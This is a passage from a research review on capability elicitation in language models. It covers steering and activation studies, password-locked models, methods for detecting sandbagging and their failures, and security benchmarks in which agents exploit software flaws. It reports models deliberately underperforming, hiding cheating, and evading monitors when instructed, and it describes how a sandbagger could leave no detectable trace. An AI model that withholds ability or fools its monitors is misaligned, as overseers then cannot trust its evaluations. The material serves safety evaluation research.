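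*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports activation patching between ordinary prompts on Gemma-2-27B, a fully trained language model. The correct answer to one prompt was a country's dialling code and to the other a capital, and each prompt named only a place in the country. In one example, copying a few activations from a dialling-code prompt about a Canadian city into a capital prompt about Florence made the model favour Ottawa. In one set of such tests, the capital of the source prompt's country became the model's first choice more than 40 per cent of the time. That capital was not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model had to supply it from stored knowledge.

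### Language models during training

Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly and consistently, and that plain prompts may not bring them out. They acknowledge that their concepts are simple and their data mostly synthetic. Colour and size are also independent in their data, while concepts in language often depend on one another.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in a language model. It used Pythia, a family of models with public copies saved throughout training, which had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512 of 143,000, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's activations, but the model's choice between the two words was still at chance.

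The model also has to learn the matrix that produces its word scores. In small models, He and colleagues found that the gap between probe and output closed sooner when the model learned this matrix faster. Part of the delay therefore came from the step that turns information into words. In the image generators, the suspected cause of the delay was instead the step that processes the prompt.

But this is weaker than a hidden ability, because at step 512 the researchers could read the information in the 6.9B model but could not get it to use that information. Even the best matrix from any other intermediate stage of training left the model's performance at chance. The gap also closed early in training on several tasks, so it is poor evidence about finished models.

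Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for an even earlier sign by measuring how strongly the training objective acts on the internal directions that encode a concept. For 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B, this effect first peaked before a probe's performance was improving fastest. For grammatical agreement, it also peaked before the model's behaviour improved. The results support the idea that internal change comes first, although a peak in this effect does not mean the model has the ability yet.

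Prompts can also work before an intervention does, so an intervention is not always the more sensitive test. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, after briefly fine-tuning each on dialogue. Prompts could make the model express anger well before a steering vector could. Steering for anger began to work only about 68 per cent of the way through training, and steering for sadness, surprise and disgust began to work even later. The researchers computed a new vector for each copy, and the early vectors were mostly noise, so steering may have failed because the vectors were poor.

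### Reasoning that a base model can already do

Similar questions arise about reasoning models, which developers make by further training a base model to work through problems at length. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to match a reasoning model's performance by steering the base model towards steps such as checking a result. Steering closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the two for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but only 11 per cent for those trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform.

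The steering used only 5 to 15 vectors for each model, so it could hardly have contained the answers. But the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, and the reasoning model also decided when to apply them. The result shows what the base model can do when the reasoning model guides it at each step, which is more help than a definition in a prompt gives.

A base model may also represent something without being able to act on it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector extracted from a base model's activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model fine-tuned from that base model made the reasoning model go back and reconsider earlier steps. In the base model, neither this vector nor one taken from the reasoning model had that effect.

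### Which internal directions can change the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a concept can be readable inside a model but hard to use. They tested 50 concepts in four language models. For a small intervention, the change in the probability of words that express the concept is approximately

σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

Here v is the direction added to the activations, Jv is the resulting change in word scores, r marks the words that express the concept, and the subscript p means that each word is weighted by its original probability. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the output reacts to the direction. The second, responsiveness, is how much the context lets the concept's probability change, and it is small if the concept's words are almost impossible or already almost certain. The third, alignment, is whether the change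 favours the concept's words over others.

An intervention worked poorly if even one factor was low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 per cent and low responsiveness by 95 per cent, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied greatly between contexts. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions with high capacity, steering with them improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. The probes' median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent.

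The study also bears on whether interventions create abilities. When steering left the text fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability it added went to words already among the model's top 2.5 per cent. This suggests that gentle steering mostly makes words the model might have written anyway more likely. The limit is loose, because 2.5 per cent of a 100,000-entry vocabulary is still 2,500 entries, and many small shifts can add up to a text the model would almost never have produced. Stronger steering also raised the probability of less likely words, most clearly in Llama and Mistral, but the text was no longer fluent.

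## Telling an unused ability from deliberate underperformance

The models in the experiments so far had no apparent reason to fail. A model can have a reason to fail a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether it could give serious help with harm, because a high score may lead the developer to restrict or retrain it. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may come from the model's own strategy, or from someone training or telling it to do badly.

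Suppose a model fails a set of questions about laboratory methods but passes once the prompt defines the central concept. The definition may have brought out a latent ability, or the model may have been withholding its answers and stopped because the longer prompt looked less like a test. The higher score fits both explanations. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is also hard to identify because it means scoring below one's ability, and the tester may not know what that ability is.

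### Three hypotheses and their predictions

A model that fails a test may lack the ability, have it without using it, or withhold it.

| Test | Lacks the ability | Has it but does not use it | Withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the prompt | Helps only by supplying what is missing | Helps if it cues the ability or changes the default | May do nothing, or may change whether the model withholds |
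| Self-written definition | Little or no help | Helps if the model can state what it knows | Hard to interpret, since the model may write a bad definition or ignore a good one |
| Score below chance | Only through a consistent misunderstanding | Only if the default favours a wrong answer | Likely if the model avoids correct answers, but not if it answers at random |
| Brief fine-tuning | Small gain, unless the examples teach the task | Large gain | Large gain, unless the model resists the training |

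Brief fine-tuning is the best of these tests for telling a missing ability from an unused or withheld one, but it can't tell those two apart. Having the model write its own definition helps little with either distinction. It brought almost no gain on Wu and Xiao's made-up vocabulary, where the model lacked the content, and a model that was withholding an ability could produce the same result.

A score below chance is not clear evidence that a model is withholding an ability. Llama-3.1-405B scored far below chance on SimpleToM's judgement questions, such as those about people who buy mouldy crisps, but nobody suspects it of withholding the ability to answer them, and it probably scored so low because it consistently misread the questions.

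A more direct test varies the stated consequences of a high score. In *Propensities Please*, the model answers data-analysis questions with or without a note saying that a high score would lead to the removal of a dangerous ability. A model that fails to use an ability should do about equally badly in both conditions, while one that withholds it because of the consequences should do worse with the note. The comparison fails if the model also withholds the ability without the note. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recommends testing models under a range of prompts rather than one fixed prompt, since the context can cause underperformance.

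### How a password differs from a definition

Researchers need models known to have a hidden ability to test which methods recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model when it did not. A model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover.

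They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it does so with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not.

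A password is an arbitrary string with no information about the task, so any gain from it must come from an ability that was already in the network. A definition lies between the instruction to imitate a translator and the dictionary. The definition of "Trademarks" in the distribution agreement was close to the dictionary, whereas the overview of Grice's theory was closer to the instruction. With most definitions, unlike with a password, the tester has to work out how much of the gain came from the text itself.

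### What fine-tuning recovered from password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock models' performance on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining code errors, and a toy task with number strings. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. When explaining code errors, the model never reached the level it showed with the password, however many examples the researchers used.

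The quality of the examples also mattered. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden level. A developer who tests its most advanced model with examples from an older one could therefore underestimate the advanced model's abilities. This could become a general problem once models surpass the people who write the examples.

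When they had no examples, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to recognise a good answer. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, but it worked poorly in mathematics, where the locked model initially gave few correct answers to reward.

Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, and training on programming could unlock mathematics, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. But training on subjects that the researchers had never locked was not very effective.

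These results can't show how easily fine-tuning would recover an ability that nobody hid on purpose. The researchers had first trained the models to do the tasks well, which may have made the hidden ability easier to recover than a natural one. In the toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards.

Hofstätter and colleagues tested harder cases in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit breaking, a form of retraining that pushes a model's activations away from their original values. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that fine-tuning could bring out the hidden abilities, but steering failed on the circuit-broken models. A failed attempt at steering is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

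### A game between hiders and seekers

All of this work started from models known to have a hidden ability. In a real test, nobody knows whether the model has one. Taylor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic recreated this uncertainty in a game in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones did.

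A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. Honest models had to stay within five points of their original scores on every test in the game. The blue team could compare models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for every sandbagger and at 50 per cent or less for every honest model.

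In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase (%) | Second phase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test, of hacking skills | 93 | 49 |
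| Baobab | Honest | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Honest | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The probabilities it gave were probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded figures above 90. The score is weak evidence with only five models, since someone tossing a coin for each would get at most one right almost a fifth of the time, so the reasons for the mistakes are more informative.

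The team relied mostly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Its transcript readers, some of them AI agents, found nothing suspicious in Cedar but plenty in the honest models. One agent thought Baobab's accuracy of 49.9 per cent on a science test was so close to 50 that it might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model with extra layers that changed only its apparent size, so the team expected more of it and took its ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging.

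Changing the prompt misled the team even more. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other additions to the prompt, including Bible verses, expecting sandbaggers to gain more than honest models. Many of these prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised honest models' scores at least as much as sandbaggers'. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew. Honest models also responded to different prompts from one another, so the team could not use the trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal. Qwen2.5-72B had shown the same sensitivity to prompts when a text on gardening helped it detect changes to its activations. A large definition effect is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, and a small one does not rule it out.

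The probes, which Taylor and colleagues had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, did better, giving clearly higher readings on Cedar than on the trusted model across many tests. But harmless habits of speech in other models also triggered the probes, and the team did not trust them enough to change its mind about Cedar.

### Why training raised the honest models' scores too

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model correctly solving a test question. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password, which convinced the team that Cedar was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

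The password had raised Oak's score on that test by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training can't have come from the ability that the red team had hidden. The example must also have improved Oak's performance in some other way, and it could do the same for an honest model. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test.

The honest models may also have had unused abilities. A model that has never seen a test's format, or that tends to give up too early, can learn a lot from one good example without having withheld anything. In other cases the example taught the answer. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against a program that always replied in the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the transcript. Training brought most models close to 100 per cent on this test. The blue team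 also kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, which would tend to inflate the gain for any model.

False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 models sandbag, and that training sharply raises the scores of all 5 and of a fifth of the other 95, which is 19 models. A tester who treated every sharp rise as proof of sandbagging would be wrong about 19 of 24 models, or about four in five.

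Taylor and colleagues still recommend this kind of training, but to measure ability rather than to detect sandbagging. A developer deciding on safeguards mainly needs to know what a model can do. If one example raises the score from 40 to 70 per cent, 70 is the better estimate, whether the model was withholding its ability or only misunderstood the format. The gains that caused false alarms in the game are useful for this purpose, except where the example gave away the answer. Detection still matters because a model that deliberately deceives its testers is a problem whatever its score.

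The training has to use the same kind of task as the test, because gains on one task may not carry over to another. Training Cedar on a science question did raise its score on the hacking test by 17 points. But Oak, which sandbagged only on the hacking test, gained 7 points on reasoning questions from a reasoning example and nothing on the hacking test. A gain that carries over also does not prove that a model was sandbagging, since the trusted Llama model gained as much on the reasoning test from a programming example as from a reasoning one.

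Other methods were less successful. Training the models not to refuse requests brought no gains, although Hofstätter and colleagues had found that it could bring them. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt sandbagging while leaving the ability intact. After the game, the researchers found that the best noise level raised scores by an average of 9 per cent where the models sandbagged and 4 per cent where they didn't, a difference too small to identify a sandbagger reliably.

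This evidence comes from two sandbagging models in the main game, both built from Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might perform well in training and then underperform again elsewhere. For open-ended research, there may also be no correct examples to train on. These limits also apply to safety arguments based on low scores, which depend heavily on whether the testers tried fine-tuning.

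### Scores below chance

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes use questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half of them right. Guessing would produce a score of 35 or less out of 100 only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so such a score suggests that the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them. The method misses most fakers, because few of them score that low.

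Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and every question had ten options, so guessing gives 10 per cent. When Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, none scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest score was 15.6 per cent, for Llama in law.

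The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi, but both followed a more specific one, to pick the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's accuracy in economics fell from 54.6 to 2.4 per cent, and Phi's in psychology from 62.6 to 3.0. In law, both stayed near chance. Both models could therefore avoid correct answers, but they didn't show this ability when told only to "underperform", much as a model may not show an ability when a question is vague but show it when the question is precise.

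A model told to answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly can score near zero without knowing the correct answers. With ten options, it only needs to spot one absurd option and choose it. A score far below chance therefore shows that the model knows something about the questions, but not that it could have answered them correctly.

Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but it mostly chose options in the middle of the list. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the content of those options explained this by rotating the order of the options in 2,000 questions. Llama chose the fifth option, E, 51.2 per cent of the time before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it, so it was favouring a position rather than the options' content. Its accuracy was 72.1 per cent when the correct answer was at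 E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A.

The content still had some influence. If Llama had ignored it, it would have been right about 50 per cent of the time when the correct answer was at E, since that is how often it chose E overall. Its accuracy there was 22 points higher, so it favoured correct answers even while underperforming, whereas a test for below-chance scores is designed to detect a model avoiding them. On individual questions, it chose the same letter before and after the rotation only 37.3 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a purely positional strategy.

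Cacioli suggests looking for sandbagging in how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten positions. If pᵢ is the share of answers at position i, the measure is

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log 10,

which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer is at the same position. Llama's value fell from 0.972 to 0.681 when it was underperforming. This measure needs only the model's answers, but the evidence comes from one small model that followed an explicit instruction. Cacioli has not measured how often other unusual prompts produce the same pattern in an honest model, and a more capable sandbagger could choose its wrong answers by content and leave no such trace.

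### Finding the signal inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for withholding directly. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that sandbagged on school science questions. Each version sandbagged because of an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking. Every version answered honestly under some known condition, such as when given a password.

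They proposed that early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer reads it when the model settles on an answer. To find the direction, they averaged the activations over 40 questions in the honest and the sandbagging condition and took the difference. They then edited the activations h at a single layer while the model was sandbagging:

h′ = h + (t − h·v)v.

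Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, h·v is how far the activations lie along it, and t is the average of h·v in the honest condition. The edit changes only the activations' component along v. The researchers predicted that it would work only if applied after the last layer that writes the signal and before the answer is settled.

They measured success by the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restored, the same kind of ratio as the recovered share R for self-written definitions. With the circuit-broken models excluded, the edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median share of 96 per cent on questions they had not used to find the direction or choose the layer. The edit sets the coordinate to the same value for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers, which is strong evidence that the models already had the knowledge.

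In the circuit-broken models, the edit failed at every layer. Tan and colleagues then inserted the intermediate results that these models store when they read the password, which restored the full ability. A tester who had tried only the first edit might have concluded that these models lacked the ability.

The method is more useful for explaining sandbagging than for detecting it. To find the direction, Tan and colleagues had to know a condition in which the model answers honestly, and an auditor who knew one could test the model under it. A successful edit also would not prove that the model had been withholding an ability, because a direction that separates failure from success might also exist in a model with an ordinary latent ability, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which reported changes to its activations under one prompt and denied them under another.

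### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some of their own checks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a check of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations. For the biology transcripts, Anthropic used a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated every transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort, and a researcher read the twenty it rated most suspicious.

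Anthropic found one possible case of sandbagging. Claude Mythos Preview had to train a program to make predictions, and it found the correct answers to the test data. It considered submitting nearly perfect predictions, but chose less accurate ones that also relied on cheating, because a perfect score would look suspicious. Anthropic notes that the model's stated aim was to hide the cheating, not to seem less capable. In four other transcripts, the model found a way to cheat and declined to use it, so a lower score can also be a sign of honesty.

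The check could find only sandbagging that left visible signs, and the researcher read only what Sonnet 4.6 had flagged. The blue team found nothing when it searched Cedar's transcripts, which shows how much such a check can miss. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk of sandbagging on tasks that test the model's ability to evade monitoring, because it had not fine-tuned the model on them.

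By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reported that monitoring found no sandbagging. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sandbagging is weaker evidence of its absence when a model is better at controlling its written reasoning.

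OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, describes a more demanding test, in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. This isn't evidence that the model sandbags without being told to, but it means that monitoring its reasoning can't rule sandbagging out.

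Written reasoning can also suggest sandbagging when none occurs. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* reports that models given programming tasks sometimes wrote that they intended to sandbag and then produced correct code. A monitor that looked only for stated intentions would have flagged models that were performing normally.

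## Dangerous-capability evaluations: what a low score can and cannot show

A model that isn't deliberately underperforming can still score low on a dangerous-capability evaluation if the prompt leaves out information the model needs. Developers use low scores to argue that a model is safe to release, so an evaluation that misses an ability can lead to the wrong decision. Several computer security benchmarks help measure this problem by testing agents on the same software flaws while varying how much information the prompt gives about them. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs commands on a computer and reads the results.

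### Security tests that vary the information

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 real, publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them within five attempts when the prompt included each flaw's public description, but only one without the descriptions.

The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as identify them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of these. With them, it failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least three of the same five. The descriptions weren't enough by themselves, since the nine other models in the study exploited none of the flaws even with them.

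Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used finer steps. They collected 40 flaws in 25 software systems, for which organisations had paid rewards to the people who reported them. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each flaw, with access to the source code and one of four amounts of information:

- nothing about the flaw;
- the name of its weakness class, such as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key";
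- the class and the title of the original report;
- the full report.

The table gives the share of flaws each agent solved at the two extremes, and the total reward for the flaws each agent found with no information and with the class named.

| Agent | No information (%) | Full report (%) | Reward, no information ($) | Reward, class named ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 3,720 | 6,630 |
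| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0 | 32.5 | 2,400 | 1,475 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 57.5 | 1,350 | 2,700 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | 67.5 | 1,025 | 3,575 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 40.0 | 1,080 | 125 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 125 | 450 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 0 | 1,350 |

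Naming the class nearly doubled the total reward, from $9,700 to $18,705, although two agents earned less. These totals are unstable, because each agent found only a few flaws and the rewards for finding one ranged from $40 to $30,485. Only two agents had success rates clearly above zero when the prompt gave the class alone, but all eight did when it also included the report's title.

Some of the improvement at the higher levels has causes other than the description the agents were given. One title contained the flaw's number in a public database, and Claude Code used that number to look up the official description on the web. The agents with the full report also had a script for checking whether their attempt had worked.

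Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym*, a much larger set of 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. At level 0 it gets only the source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashes, and level 3 adds the repair itself. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws at level 0, 9.4 per cent at level 1, and a much higher share at levels 2 and 3.

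*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. At the lowest hint level, an agent gets only the application's address. At higher levels, it also learns which pages have flaws, and then which type of flaw each page has. GPT-5.5, the best of the six systems, solved 16.1 per cent of these tasks with only the address and 33.0 per cent with more specific hints.

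### Naming a weakness and describing a flaw

The name of a weakness class is mainly a cue, because it gives no facts about the program being tested. An agent that recognises the class must still search the code for an instance of it. A description of the flaw does give facts about the program, much as the definition of "Trademarks" gave facts about one contract. A score that rises when the prompt names the class is therefore better evidence of an unused ability than one that rises when the prompt describes the flaw.

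The name is a hint, because the agent learns from it which of nearly 1,000 classes is present, just as the letter "P" is a hint to the host city of the 1900 Olympics. Giving the agent the name of a wrong but plausible class would show whether it benefits from knowing what is there or only from having something specific to look for.

Whether the prompt names the class of flaw matters less to an attacker, because the list of classes is public. Zhang and colleagues compare naming the class to giving the agent more computation, because there are few enough classes to try each one. With the class named, their agents cost about $1,050 in total, or roughly $3.30 for each combination of agent and flaw. At that rate, trying 1,000 classes on one system would cost about $3,300, and trying a shortlist of common ones would cost far less.

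In CyberGym, the description also clarifies the task. An agent at level 0 may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only for a crash that the repair prevents, even if it finds a different flaw that is equally real. Part of the rise from 3.5 to 9.4 per cent may therefore come from telling GPT-4.1 which flaw counts.

The description may also have helped GPT-4.1 recall reports from its training data. For flaws made public before the training data's cutoff, the success rate rose from about 3.5 per cent without the description to 9.7 per cent with it. For later flaws, it rose from 3.5 to 5.6 per cent (5 to 8 successes out of 142). But the second group is small, and the difference between the two groups when the model had the description could be due to chance.

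### Finding flaws without hints

The low scores without hints in BountyBench and CyberGym come from 2025 models, and today's best models are much stronger. OpenSSF, an open-source software security foundation, reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 solved 244 of 304 benchmark flaws (80.3 per cent). A fuzzer, which automatically feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, solved 26.3 per cent. By November 2026, the three leading models on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing security bugs, scored between 78 and 80 per cent. Such scores measure unaided discovery only if the prompt gives no hint about the flaw, so they can't be compared directly with BountyBench's no-information level.

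Previously unknown flaws are cleaner evidence, because no prompt could have described them. Wang and colleagues ran two agents on the latest versions of 431 software projects without describing any flaw. GPT-5 found 22 unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 7, although it had scored only 3.5 per cent at level 0. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also found unknown flaws outside the benchmark, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program.

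The 431 projects contained 1,748 programs to test, so even GPT-5 found only about one flaw for every 80 programs. A very low success rate on a benchmark can still matter if an attacker can cheaply try thousands of targets.

### Why a low score is not an upper bound

A success on an evaluation sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure does not set an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart describe a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the memory flaws of one type. With a new scaffold (the software that runs a model as an agent), the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

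A low score on CyberGym can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5 scored 7.7 per cent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with a high setting. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with each of four scaffolds but solved different tasks with each. Together, the four scaffolds solved 18.4 per cent of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone, though running a single scaffold four times would probably have produced some of that increase. o4-mini scored low partly because it often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which is weak evidence about its knowledge of security.

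Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing part of a skill from the prompt itself. Suppose it can do four of the five steps in a dangerous task and fails the test because of the fifth. A user who pastes in an explanation of that step may get the whole task done. For an evaluator, this result is dangerous whether the explanation taught the model something new or brought out an ability it already had.

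A low score can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, assess the risk of misuse if they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. The score would then put an upper bound on what those attackers could get from the model, though not on what it can do in general. This bound would depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because someone who steals them can fine-tune the model and use methods the evaluators never tried.

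### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketch one for cyberattacks that relies on an inability argument. The developer argues that the model could not provide dangerous help even if it had no safeguards. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose the easiest ways in which the model could add to the risk. One is to let a person with no technical expertise find flaws in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
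2. Choose proxy tasks, which stand in for that work in a test.
3. Show that the model does not let the less skilled attacker perform those tasks as well as the more skilled one.

The developer wants to claim that the model is poor at finding flaws, but can show only that it fails a set of tasks. The broader claim also requires assuming that the tasks and test conditions represent real use. Goemans and colleagues recommend stating this assumption and listing its defeaters, the specific ways the argument could fail. A missing definition is one defeater. If real users would explain a concept that the test left unexplained, the test conditions were not representative, even if the tasks were well chosen.

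Let s be the score in the test, T the threshold for concern, and g the elicitation gap, meaning the points that better prompts, tools or training could add. The inability argument requires

s + g < T.

Nobody can directly measure g, the gap between a model's measured score and the highest score users could get from it by changing the prompt. If a definition that users could supply raises the score by D points, then g is at least D. A developer who allows a safety margin of m points is assuming that g is no larger than m. If such a definition raises the score by more than m points, that assumption is false. A small increase does not show that g is small, because another prompt might raise the score more.

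Developers also rely on a safety buffer, expecting weaker warning-sign abilities to appear early enough for them to add safeguards before dangerous abilities emerge. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the initial version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discuss this buffer. A better way of prompting could bring out both kinds of ability at once, so the buffer could disappear without further training.

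### What users can draw out and what inputs can unlock

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a human adversary could achieve with a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become if something in its deployment inputs unlocks dangerous behaviour.

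For the human bound, the developer compares its red team, the testers who play attackers, with real attackers. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. Attackers' methods improve over time, so the developer has to repeat the test. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can use every later advance in fine-tuning and scaffolds, and no red team can represent the whole research community.

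A missed definition most directly threatens the human bound. Adding a paragraph to a prompt requires no programming or access to the model's weights, so a red team may outnumber the attackers and still miss an ability that one specialist could bring out by explaining the right concept. Comparing the two groups' size and general skill would not reveal the problem, so the developer has to ask whether the red team knows the concepts that a specialist in each dangerous field would think to mention.

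The other bound may not hold if a definition can reach the model without an attacker. An agent might find one in a manual, on a web page or in a colleague's notes, much as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B began to report changes to its activations after reading about introspection. An agent might also write the definition itself partway through a long task. This could work if the model's own definitions produce most of the improvement that a supplied definition does, but if they produce almost none, the definition probably has to come from outside.

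Barnett and Thiergart regard missed abilities as a greater problem for autonomous systems than for misuse. An evaluator concerned with misuse needs to find only the abilities that people could bring out, but a misaligned system acting alone might use abilities that no person had discovered. The recovered share gives partial evidence about the second case, because it tests one way a model could bring out its own abilities, and an autonomous model might have others.

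Training can also fail to reveal an ability that depends on one concept. Developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research argues that this training should remove habits that appear during it, such as a general reluctance to help with harmful tasks. A failure to use one rare concept may never appear during this training, and so may remain afterward. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is more likely to reveal the ability, but only if the examples require the concept. Redwood Research imagines a developer who splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. A problem that affects only one task could fall in the test half, so the training would not correct it.

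### Elicitation in official practice

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the government's evaluators try to avoid underestimating models. They call elicitation "part science, part craft" and say that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Similarly, in the introspection experiments, a single document helped two Qwen models and made a Llama model worse.

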